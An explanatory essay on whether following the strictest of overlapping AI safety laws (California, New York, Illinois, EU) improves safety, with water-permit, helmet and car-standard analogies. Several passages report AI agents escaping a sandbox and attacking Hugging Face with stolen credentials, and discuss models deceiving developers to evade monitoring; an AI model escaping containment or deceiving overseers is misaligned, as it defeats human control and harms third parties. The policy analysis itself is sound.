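# Whether following the strictest of overlapping AI safety rules makes AI systems safer

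## Overlapping AI safety rules and the idea of following the strictest

A company that builds or sells an artificial intelligence (AI) system often has to follow several bodies of safety rules, or regimes, at once, each with its own scope, duties and enforcer. California has one law for the largest AI models, New York and Illinois have others, and the European Union has a general AI statute alongside its older product laws. A common response is the strictest-rule approach, in which the company meets the most demanding rule that applies and treats the rest as met. This should save work, but it is harder to establish whether it makes the AI system safer.

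### One developer under four regimes

Suppose a company earns several billion dollars a year and sells access to its large language model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. It trained the model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), the usual measure of how much computing went into a model.

The three state laws that bind this company follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Each applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold or have started to. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included. Each law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious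 injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists ten topics that a large developer must address in a published safety framework, its written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. The developer largely decides what to promise on each topic, but it must then follow the framework and can be fined up to $1 million for a breach. It must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments with each new model, and every three months it must send the state's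 Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its own internal use of its models. It must report serious incidents and may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and she signed the revisions on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the revisions as an alignment with SB 53. Some later summaries still give the old thresholds. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lists a test of $100 million in computing costs and a 100-person casualty threshold for New York, but the amended text contains neither. The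 remaining distinctive features of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are mostly administrative. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, receives the reports, can write further rules, and charges large developers for its running costs. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

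Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act repeats the ten topics and the higher penalties. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, and to publish a redacted copy of the result.

The European regime covers more models because its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the regime, can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The AI Act requires providers of covered models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's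 safety and security chapter, but Meta has not and must show by other adequate means that it complies. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and, before a model reaches the EU market, a report explaining why they judge its risks acceptable. The code's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which the state laws omit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that European rules cover a wider range of models, risks and harms than those of any American state.

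| Regime | Developers covered | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions in both directions | European AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
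| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Attorney General; Illinois Emergency Management Agency | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

As of early December 2026, only two of the four regimes are in operation. The New York and Illinois laws start within weeks, unless Congress overrides them, and the first Illinois audit is more than a year away.

The EU has postponed a large part of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law delays the main duties for "high-risk" systems, which are AI systems put to sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product has until 2 August 2028. Pearce,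 a lawyer at K&L Gates, points out that the duties for general-purpose models stay on schedule. The developer therefore gets no extra time for its language model, only for any high-risk systems it also sells, such as a tool for screening job applicants.

### An AI medical device

Rules also overlap within a single jurisdiction. In the EU, software that finds tumours in scans is a medical device, so the Medical Devices Regulation applies. If it is also a high-risk AI system, the AI Act applies too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, confirms that the AI Act works "in conjunction with" the product laws listed in Section A of the Act's first annex, which include device law. To avoid duplication, the Commission may limit an AI Act duty where a matching duty in a listed product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at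 least as well. The Commission judges which rules are equivalent, so firms do not have to guess.

The arrangement may not last. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B, according to the text reproduced in amendments by CPME (2026), the association of European doctors. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to Section B products only if the EU adds them to the product law through further legislation. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that the reform would take the whole sector out of the AI Act. TÜV-Verband represents German testing companies, some of which certify medical devices, so it has a commercial interest as well as a technical one. By contrast, RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports calls at a Barcelona conference for simpler AI rules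 in healthcare products. Parliament's health committee has approved a version of the reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) puts the plenary vote in December 2026. A device maker that built its compliance around the AI Act as the strictest regime could find that the Act's main duties never apply to it.

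### Why companies might follow the strictest rule

The law firm White & Case warns in *AI Watch*, its online tracker of AI laws, that international businesses "may be forced to adopt a 'highest common denominator' approach". The warning concerns the definition of AI. Laws disagree about what counts as AI, and several may apply at once, so a firm may have to use the strictest definition to decide which of its products need attention. White & Case is predicting what businesses will have to do, and does not claim there that this will make AI systems safer. Levi and colleagues, who practise at the law firm Skadden, give more practical advice, which is to work out how a compliance programme for Illinois can fit into the programmes a developer may already have for California and New York.

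A company that follows the strictest rules can have one team run one set of tests and write one framework. The three state laws make this easy in places, since each accepts a developer's ordinary model card (the document that many companies publish with a new model) if it contains the required information. Following the strictest rules also lowers legal risk, because a company unsure whether a particular law covers it will already have done what that law requires. People also naturally presume that stricter rules make AI systems safer, but they rarely argue for it, and the law firms' advice concerns cost and legal exposure.

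Even the legal benefit is limited. All three state laws make their duties cumulative with duties under other laws, so complying with one does not excuse a developer from another. Each has an equivalence clause, which lets compliance with another regime's rule count as compliance with its own, but only for federal rules that the state has designated. Compliance with EU rules therefore does not count. In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, compliance with a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole Act, provided the rule also requires independent audits.

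### Three versions of the approach

People who recommend following the strictest rule can mean different things by it. The simplest version is to adopt one regime whole. A developer might decide that the EU's code is the most demanding and run its whole business by it. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from SB 315, would give this some legal backing. A developer that had already written a comparable safety protocol could satisfy one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements under the EU's AI Act.

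In a second version, the developer takes the most demanding form of each duty from whichever regime contains it. Here the combined duties would include the EU's wider range of risks, New York's detailed framework and the Illinois audit. In the third version, the developer satisfies every rule in full, including the parts that don't strengthen any safeguard. For example, New York requires a disclosure statement every two years and Illinois requires one every year, but filing in Illinois doesn't meet the New York requirement.

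If one regime were the strictest on every point, these versions would be equivalent, because satisfying that regime would satisfy the others. They differ when each regime is the most demanding on some point. A developer that adopts the EU code whole does not have the Illinois audit, while one that works from combined duties has the audit but may still miss a filing. Only the third version guarantees that the company complies with the law everywhere. The difference in safety between the second and third is probably small, since the third mostly adds paperwork for particular offices, though an office cannot act on an incident that nobody has reported to it.

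### Compliance and safety

Compliance means that a company has met its legal duties, while safety here means a lower chance of harm or less severe harm. A company can break a rule without hurting anyone, for instance by filing a form late, and it can comply fully but still release a dangerous model. The second case is a real possibility under laws like California's, because they hold a developer largely to commitments it wrote itself, and modest commitments are easier to keep. The Illinois audit does not rule this out, since METR reads it as a check on whether the developer followed the required steps.

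The California legislature's findings in SB 53 state an intention to create more transparency, and add that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Such laws are meant to improve safety indirectly. Publication lets outsiders see what a developer has promised, and the threat of a penalty makes the promise harder to drop. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That may well be right, but the safety gain then depends on what developers promise and on who is checking.

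An attack in July 2026 shows how much the two ideas can differ. Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had carried it out after escaping a testing environment and using stolen credentials, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). SB 53 had been in force for six months, but the attack does not establish whether OpenAI had complied with it. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, bodily injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so a break-in that injures nobody may fall outside it.

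### What has to be true for the approach to work

Whether following the strictest rule makes a system safer depends on five conditions. If one of them fails, the safety gain shrinks and may disappear.

1. A strictest rule exists. Rule A is stricter than rule B if everything A permits is also permitted by B, and B permits more. A shorter deadline for the same report is easy to rank this way. A yearly audit in one regime and a longer list of risks in another are not.
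2. The company can meet the rules together. A duty to keep full records of what users typed, for later investigation, would sit badly with a duty to delete personal data quickly.
3. The company applies the rules everywhere. New York's law reaches only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer that wants a looser version of its product for other markets has to be willing to forgo it.
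4. The rules reduce the real danger. A demanding duty can be aimed at the wrong hazard, or can produce documents that change nothing about how the model behaves.
5. The danger, or the approval, does not move somewhere laxer. Users whom one model refuses may turn to another with weaker safeguards, and a company that faces a strict regulator or auditor may go looking for a more lenient one.

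## How the strictest rule is identified

Two rules can be ranked by comparing what each permits a company to do. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours, for example, permits a report after one hour or after 71, but forbids a first report on the fifth day. If P(A) is the set of all designs and practices that rule A permits, then A is stricter than B when P(B) contains everything in P(A) and more. A company that obeys A then also obeys B, which is why following the strictest rule can work.

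If each rule permits something that the other forbids, neither is stricter. A company under both can do only what both permit, P(A) ∩ P(B), which is smaller than either set and may be empty. Cost is a poor guide to strictness in this sense, since a developer can pay for the Illinois audit, pass it, and still breach the EU code. Scope matters a great deal, though, because a law that does not cover an event permits any response to it, including not reporting it.

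### Water permits

Rules are easy to rank by strictness when they limit the same measured quantity in the same direction. American water law relies on this. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit under the Clean Water Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. The permit writer has to consider two kinds of limit.

EPA's *Permit Limits-TBELs and WQBELs* describes technology-based and water-quality-based limits. A technology-based limit requires the level of treatment that available equipment can achieve, but the factory may use any method to meet it. EPA's manual for permit writers explains that the agency develops these limits without regard to their effect on the receiving water. A water-quality-based limit is based on the quality standard the state sets for the river. For rivers that fall short of the standard, the state calculates how much of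 a pollutant the water can take from all sources, with a margin of safety, and divides that amount among the dischargers. If the technology-based limit would leave the river below its standard, the permit writer must impose a stricter limit based on water quality.

Suppose the technology-based limit for a pollutant is 30 parts per million, but protecting the river requires a limit of 12. Any discharge that meets the limit of 12 also meets the limit of 30, so the permit writer can include only the limit of 12.

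This doesn't work when the two limits measure different things. According to *Permits and state permit programs*, a chapter in a law textbook, a limit of 30 parts per million is much more stringent as a maximum at every instant than as a monthly average. Suppose one limit is an instantaneous maximum of 30 and the other is a monthly average of 20. A factory that discharges a steady 25 meets the maximum but fails the average. A factory that usually discharges 10, with one short spike to 40, meets the average but fails the maximum. Neither limit is stricter, even though one number is lower, so a permit needs both limits to protect against both patterns. The federal regulation allows for this in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, by referring to requirements "in addition to or more stringent than" the national guidelines.

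### Deadlines for reporting an AI incident

Incident reporting seems to be the AI rule most like a water permit, because every regime sets a deadline and a shorter deadline is harder to meet. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, according to the statute as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. New York and Illinois give 72 hours. All three states also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident could soon kill or badly injure someone.

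The EU code sets its deadlines by type of harm. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code, gives these limits for the first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights

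The definitions of a reportable incident show that New York and Illinois are not stricter than the EU for everything except infrastructure, although these numbers alone suggest they are. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three states define a critical safety incident identically and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls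 or monitoring, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt. The theft falls outside the first category because there was no injury. It falls outside the second because a catastrophic risk has to involve the model doing something, such as helping to build a weapon, and the model did nothing. The 24-hour duty doesn't apply either, since it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. None of the three states therefore requires a report. The EU code lists the exfiltration of model weights, meaning that someone accesses them or moves them out of secure storage without authorisation, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory has five days to report. The laws with the shorter 72-hour deadline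 don't cover the theft.

Even under the European rules, a developer could argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a "serious incident", though the argument is probably weak. The AI Act's definitions override the code's glossary, and the Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents would not settle the point because, as the law firm Freshfields notes, it covers only high-risk systems and not the separate duty on general-purpose models. But the code explicitly sets a deadline for exfiltration, and the Commission has built on that part of the code. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose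 AI models* describes an official form from November 2025 whose fields follow the code's list of required information.

For the second event, suppose a model disrupts infrastructure by permanently disabling a regional water company's control system, causing $300 million of damage but no injuries. The EU code gives the developer two days to report. Because nobody was hurt and the damage was less than $1 billion, the event falls below the state laws' threshold for a catastrophic risk. The developer doesn't have to report it to the states unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. If the water company had its controls running again the next day, the disruption might not count as "irreversible" under the EU code, and the code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks might apply instead.

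The table lists these events alongside three others. The state deadlines drop to 24 hours if a covered incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Event | California | New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No duty | No duty | 5 days |
| Irreversible infrastructure disruption, $300 million damage, nobody hurt | No duty | No duty | 2 days |
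| The same disruption through an unsupervised cyberattack, with over $1 billion in property damage | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days |
| Loss of control that kills one person | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| A model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk, but causes no harm | 15 days | 72 hours | No specific deadline |

On timing, New York's rule is stricter than California's because it covers the same events and allows less time for each. Neither New York's rule nor the EU's is stricter in every row, since the EU's is stricter in the first three and New York's in the last two.

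Deadlines also can't be compared by length alone, because they start at different points. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's 72 hours run from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas California's 15 days run from its discovery. The EU's deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be well after the harm. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

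The reports also differ in content. The states require little more than the date, a short plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. The EU code requires the first report to cover the chain of events, the people harmed and the company's response, and it requires an analysis of root causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. The faster report contains less detail, so a developer that sent New York's version to the EU on the third day would meet the EU's deadline but leave out required information.

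The same attack shows how hard it can be to tell whether a law covers an event. Arnold and Llerena consider it under the fourth category of the state definition. They think the models may have deceived OpenAI, though the models might simply have used every available means to solve their task. The test measured hacking ability and, as far as the two lawyers know, was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so they think the exclusion for evaluations arguably doesn't apply. Their greatest doubt is whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED, however, reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The lawyers' reading fits the statute better, because the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. But if careful readers can disagree about one well-publicised event,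 a company's compliance team can't expect to determine within the first 72 hours whether a law applies.

### The shortest deadline with the widest definition

One law is stricter than another on timing only if its reporting deadline is never longer and is shorter for at least one event. If a law does not cover an event, its deadline for that event counts as infinite. A company under several laws can meet all their deadlines by using the shortest one for each event. Under the laws in the table, it then has five days to report stolen weights and 72 hours to report a death after a loss of control.

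A busy company may prefer the simpler method of applying the shortest ordinary deadline in any of the laws, which is two days, to every event that any of them covers. The resulting rule is stricter than the event-by-event minimum, and no legislature wrote it. The company would have two days to report stolen weights, and the same two days to report a suspected infringement of fundamental rights, for which the EU code allows fifteen.

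A company using either method could say it takes the most demanding version of each duty, but the methods differ in what counts as a single duty. If "report this kind of event by this date" is one duty, the combined duties are exactly what the laws require. But if the definition of the event and the deadline are separate duties, the company picks the most demanding version of each and creates a requirement that none of the laws contains.

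New York's legislature came fairly close to writing such a rule. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's note on the RAISE Act before its revision, describes a 72-hour deadline and a wider definition of a safety incident. That definition could include the compromise or release of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that text, the theft in the example might well have been reportable in New York within three days. The revision kept the deadline but adopted California's narrower definition. The EU code has a wide definition but, for most types of harm, a longer deadline.

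There are reasons to choose the definition and the deadline together. Arnold and Llerena want a much wider definition than the states have, which they argue is workable if the report takes little effort, and would keep narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. They also think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, may allow a slower report, so that staff can deal with the problem first. Where speed would get in the way, they suggest a simple notice followed by a fuller account. A company that combines the widest definition with the shortest deadline loses this balance, but its staff have a single instruction to follow in an emergency.

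A developer that voluntarily tells California about a theft outside the definition of a critical safety incident may also lose some confidentiality. California exempts reports of these incidents from its public records law, but the exemption in Counsel Stack's text covers reports submitted under the incident-reporting section, and it may not protect a voluntary report. Lawyers might advise the developer to tell the state less, or nothing, which would undo part of the benefit of reporting more events.

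### Computing thresholds

The computing thresholds look much easier to rank. The EU's is 10²⁵ operations and the states' is 10²⁶, so the EU's rule is wider on this one measure. A company that used 10²⁵ as its internal trigger would catch every model above either threshold.

The EU rules and the US state laws each cover some models that the other does not. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sold in Europe falls under the EU rules but is too small for the state laws. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and offered only in the United States falls under the state laws but not the EU rules, which, as METR explains, cover models that a company deploys or will deploy in the EU. The European AI Office can also exempt large models and add small ones, which makes the scope of the EU rules less certain.

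The figure also depends on which computing counts. The state definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces for California, count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training run. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the 10²⁶ threshold.

The European threshold may not be permanent either. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter published a statement with it, and the Future of Life Institute reproduces their concerns. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to respond, for example by setting a new threshold or giving providers a quick way to contest their inclusion. If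 the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the EU would lose its lead in strictness on this point, even though its requirements for the largest developers would not change.

### Lists of covered risks

The rules come closer to a clear ranking when compared by the risks they cover. The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Signatories must also look for other risks of five broad types, including risks to public health and to society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to democratic processes and the environment. The state laws cover only a few routes to harm, and only when the harm is above a casualty or damage threshold. The risk that a model might help someone poison 20 people could be systemic under the code but would not meet the states' definition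 of a catastrophic risk.

The EU list therefore contains nearly everything on the state list. The main gap is geographical, because the code treats a risk as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market. A danger confined to one American city could in theory fall outside the code, but a model that posed such a danger there would usually pose it in European cities too.

A longer list of what a developer must examine doesn't by itself make the whole regime stricter, because other provisions determine what the developer must do about the results. Under the state laws, much of what it must do comes from its own safety framework. A company that promises never to release a model with a certain capability is permitted to do less under SB 53 than a competitor with vaguer promises. The same statute can thus be stricter than the EU code on some point for one company and laxer for another.

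The EU code's requirements can change without any amendment to its text. The code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. An approach that satisfied the code in 2025 may therefore fall short in 2027. AI developers also often have to predict how a regulator will interpret a word like "appropriate" before they can say what a rule permits, whereas a factory can measure its discharge and compare it with a number.

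### Who decides which rule is stricter

Company lawyers are usually the first to decide which rule is strictest, and they mostly do so in private. The law firm Kilpatrick thought companies might design their incident procedures around New York's shorter deadline, and it called a single set of controls for both states the "lowest-regret strategy". The advice was sensible for the law as Governor Hochul first signed it, but a company still relying on the firm's note would have the wrong definition of an incident.

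Detailed comparisons can contain such errors too. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck correctly describes the two incident definitions as identical. But her commentary also says New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. That requirement appears in Kilpatrick's account of the older text, not in the amended section on reporting. A compliance team that relied on the commentary might wait for evidence the law no longer requires and miss the 72-hour reporting deadline.

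Regulators help identify the stricter rule when a statute requires them to compare rules. Under the equivalence clauses, a state office may accept a federal reporting rule only if it is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. None of the three laws defines "stricter". Suppose Congress required reports within 48 hours, but only for incidents that kill someone. The federal deadline would be shorter and the federal definition narrower, so neither rule would be stricter by the test of permitted sets. The state office would have to decide whether faster reporting made up for covering fewer incidents. In water law, the permit writer makes a similar judgement before the factory gets its permit, and usually has numbers to work with.

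Courts are the last to interpret the rules, and they do so only if someone brings a case. In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general, not private citizens, can bring a civil suit over these duties, so a developer's own reading may go unchallenged for years.

Water law suggests how judges might approach the question. Federal law restricts "backsliding", in which a renewed permit is less stringent than the old one. *NWEA v. DEQ* concerned a permit that had lost a condition about the state of the river itself. By the test of permitted sets, deleting a condition can only loosen a permit or leave it unchanged. But according to LexBlog, a legal commentary site, the deletion was not backsliding, because the old condition was an open-ended obligation and no limit on the discharge itself had become looser. This reasoning compares each limit with its counterpart and gives less weight to everything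 else the permit allows. A court that treated AI reporting the same way could compare the deadlines and find the imagined 48-hour federal rule stricter than New York's, even though a developer would no longer have to report a model that had deceived it.

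## When two strict rules pull a design in opposite directions

When neither of two rules is stricter, a company has to satisfy both. If no product can, the rules truly conflict. In a trade-off, a product can satisfy both, but any change that improves protection against one danger weakens it against another. Some apparent conflicts can be reconciled, usually because one law contains an exception for the other. Motorcycle helmets are a good first example because engineers have argued over their standards for decades and have tested the helmets.

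### Soft and hard helmets

A motorcycle helmet has a stiff shell over a liner of polystyrene foam. In a crash the foam crushes and slows the head over a short distance. Softer foam slows the head more gently but needs more distance. Once the foam has no more room to crush, the head takes the rest of the shock almost at once. A head that falls from a height *h* and slows at a constant *n* times gravity (*n* g) stops in a distance of about *h*/*n*. At 150 g, a fall of six feet (1.83 metres) takes 12 millimetres of crushing and a fall of ten feet takes 20. A liner that could crush by only 12 millimetres would have to slow the ten-foot fall at 250 g. Real deceleration rises and falls during the impact, but there is still a trade-off between slowing the head gently and absorbing a harder fall.

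Two American motorcycle helmet standards favour different liners. Every motorcycle helmet sold in the US must meet *Standard No. 218; Motorcycle helmets* (2021), set by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. In its drop tests, deceleration may never exceed 400 g, and may exceed 200 g for no more than 2 milliseconds in total and 150 g for no more than 4. These limits favour a soft liner. The Snell Foundation, a private non-profit, runs a voluntary standard that tests helmets with harder impacts and sets no limit on duration, which favours a stiff liner.

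Thom and Hurt (1992), in *Conflicts of Contemporary Motorcycle Helmet Standards*, tested 24 helmets labeled as meeting both the federal and Snell standards. They used the tests from each standard that helmets were most likely to fail. Fourteen helmets failed a federal requirement, ten failed a Snell requirement, and five failed both, so only five of the 24 passed every test. This choice of tests makes the failure rates look worse than a full set of tests would, but a helmet labeled as meeting both standards should pass all of them.

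All 14 federal failures were for staying above 200 g for more than 2 milliseconds. No helmet exceeded the 400 g peak limit. Thom and Hurt found that peak and duration rose together so closely that a helmet at the 2-millisecond limit would typically peak at about 253 g. The duration limit therefore made the federal standard stricter in practice than Snell's on how gently a helmet must slow the head, even though the federal peak limit of 400 g was higher than Snell's 2005 limit of 300 g.

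Two helmets show the conflict most clearly. One had a very soft liner, with a density of about 32 kilograms per cubic metre. It passed the federal tests easily but failed on Snell's first blow against a rounded anvil. The other had a liner about two and a half times as dense. It passed Snell's tests easily but failed all four federal impacts.

Helmets labelled only for the federal standard failed 10 of 96 impacts in the federal tests, compared with 27 of 96 for helmets with both labels. But five of the 12 federal-only helmets failed at least once, so the Snell standard can't explain every case of a maker not meeting the law.

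Thom and Hurt also dropped 30 more helmets onto a flat surface to imitate real crashes. From six feet, the federal-only helmets averaged 189 g and the dual-labelled ones 210 g. From ten feet, the averages were 254 g and 251 g, which was not a significant difference. Earlier accident research at their university had found that a six-foot drop was as severe as the 90th percentile of real impacts, and a ten-foot drop roughly the 99th. On flat ground, the dual-labelled helmets therefore transmitted a harder blow in ordinary crashes and had no measurable benefit in very severe ones. However, these drops didn't include a rounded surface, where a stiff helmet should do better.

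### Snell's reply

The same dispute returned in 2005, when *Motorcyclist* magazine published tests that Thom had carried out and ranked Snell helmets last. The Snell Foundation's *Technical Response* (2005) accepted the measurements but not the conclusion. It argued that the risk of injury stays low until deceleration reaches some threshold and then jumps, so making a helmet softer gains little if it already keeps deceleration below that threshold. If that is right, the difference between 189 g and 210 g matters only if the threshold is near those values, and experts disagree about where it is.

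Snell also argued that helmets are already as thick as riders will tolerate, so makers have to choose between a softer liner and one that can absorb a harder blow. A soft liner may also fail suddenly against a post or a rock, which concentrates the force on a small area. How much this matters depends on what riders hit. The Los Angeles research that Thom and Hurt relied on found that they mostly hit flat surfaces, usually the road. Snell cited a European study in which riders hit a round object in 79% of cases and a flat one in 9%, though it acknowledged that "round object" could cover many shapes.

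Becker, Anishchenko and Palmer (2015), in *Motorcycle Helmet Impact Response at Various Levels of Severity*, compared seven helmet models certified to both the Snell and federal standards with eight certified only to the federal one. They found significant differences only at impact speeds above 8 metres per second, where the Snell helmets transmitted less shock. At lower speeds they judged the two groups equivalent. The magazine webBikeWorld reports a similar result from an earlier study, in which a Snell helmet and a European one both transmitted just under 100 g in impacts at 3.9 metres per second.

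These results are evidence against the claim that Snell helmets are harsh in minor crashes, but they don't quite contradict the 1992 tests. A six-foot drop reaches about 6 metres per second, and Becker and colleagues tested at 5 and 8 but not in between. Their helmets also met a later version of the Snell standard. The work was Snell's own, as the Snell Foundation's *Motorcycle Helmet Impact Response* (2019) makes clear. With 15 models, a modest difference could easily fall short of statistical significance. Nobody in this dispute has shown that riders in one kind of helmet die or suffer serious head injuries less often, and Thom and Hurt say the Los Angeles accident data showed no such difference.

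### One helmet standard becomes two

The conflict was sharper in Europe, where street helmets must meet ECE 22, a regulation that requires softer helmets than the American rule does. According to webBikeWorld's *snell 2010 standard*, a large helmet might meet both ECE 22 and the older Snell standard, but a smaller one could not. Manufacturers had to make separate versions without Snell certification for European riders.

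The Snell Memorial Foundation revised its helmet standard for 2010 so that one design could meet both its standard and government rules. Replying to a September 2009 *New York Times* article, Snell denied any real conflict between the two and pointed to a helmet already on sale in Europe that met both. Ten years later, the revision had mostly failed to achieve its aim. Snell's *2020 Standard for Protective Headgear* (2019) reports that only one manufacturer had obtained European approval for helmets certified to Snell's 2015 standard.

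Snell then split its standard in two. Version D kept the harder tests and suited American and Japanese rules, while version R reduced the test severity to fit European ones. Snell wrote that any advantage of one over the other was likely to be slight and would depend on the accident. It also added the Head Injury Criterion to version R because the European rules used it, although its directors firmly believed the measure had little value for judging helmets. A manufacturer that treats every requirement in version R as a safety improvement would be valuing this measure more highly than Snell's directors did.

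Snell Foundation's *2025 Standard for Protective Headgear* (2024) still has two versions, because the current European regulation "appears to be incompatible" with Snell's earlier standards. Both versions now include the same tests of glancing blows, which twist the head. Snell expects version R to allow a single helmet to satisfy American, Japanese and European law, but few manufacturers had used it by late 2025. Snell Foundation's *Snell Certified M2025R Motorcycle Helmets* (2025) listed two models. The federal limits are still 400, 200 and 150 g, and the federal tests have stayed largely unchanged since 1973, according to Bendig and Wietholter's *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Test Procedures* (2026).

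### Cars built to American and European rules

Two sets of rules can have different strengths without conflicting, as European and American car standards show. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) found that cars built to EU rules did better in frontal and side crashes, and cars built to US rules did better in rollovers. European driver-side mirrors reduced the risk of lane-change crashes more, while American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see. Researchers at the University of Michigan and SAFER, a Swedish vehicle-safety centre, led the study. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, whose members could save money if the EU and US accepted each other's cars, paid for it.

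Crashes in Europe and America differ, so the researchers couldn't compare injury rates directly. They built one statistical model of injury risk from American cars and another from European cars, and applied both to the same crashes. A journal version by Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) gives the estimated chance that an occupant in such a crash dies or is seriously injured.

| Crashes | American cars | European cars |
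|---|---|---|
| Frontal and side, in the US | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Frontal and side, in the EU | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollovers, in the US | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollovers, in the EU | 6.7% | 10.3% |

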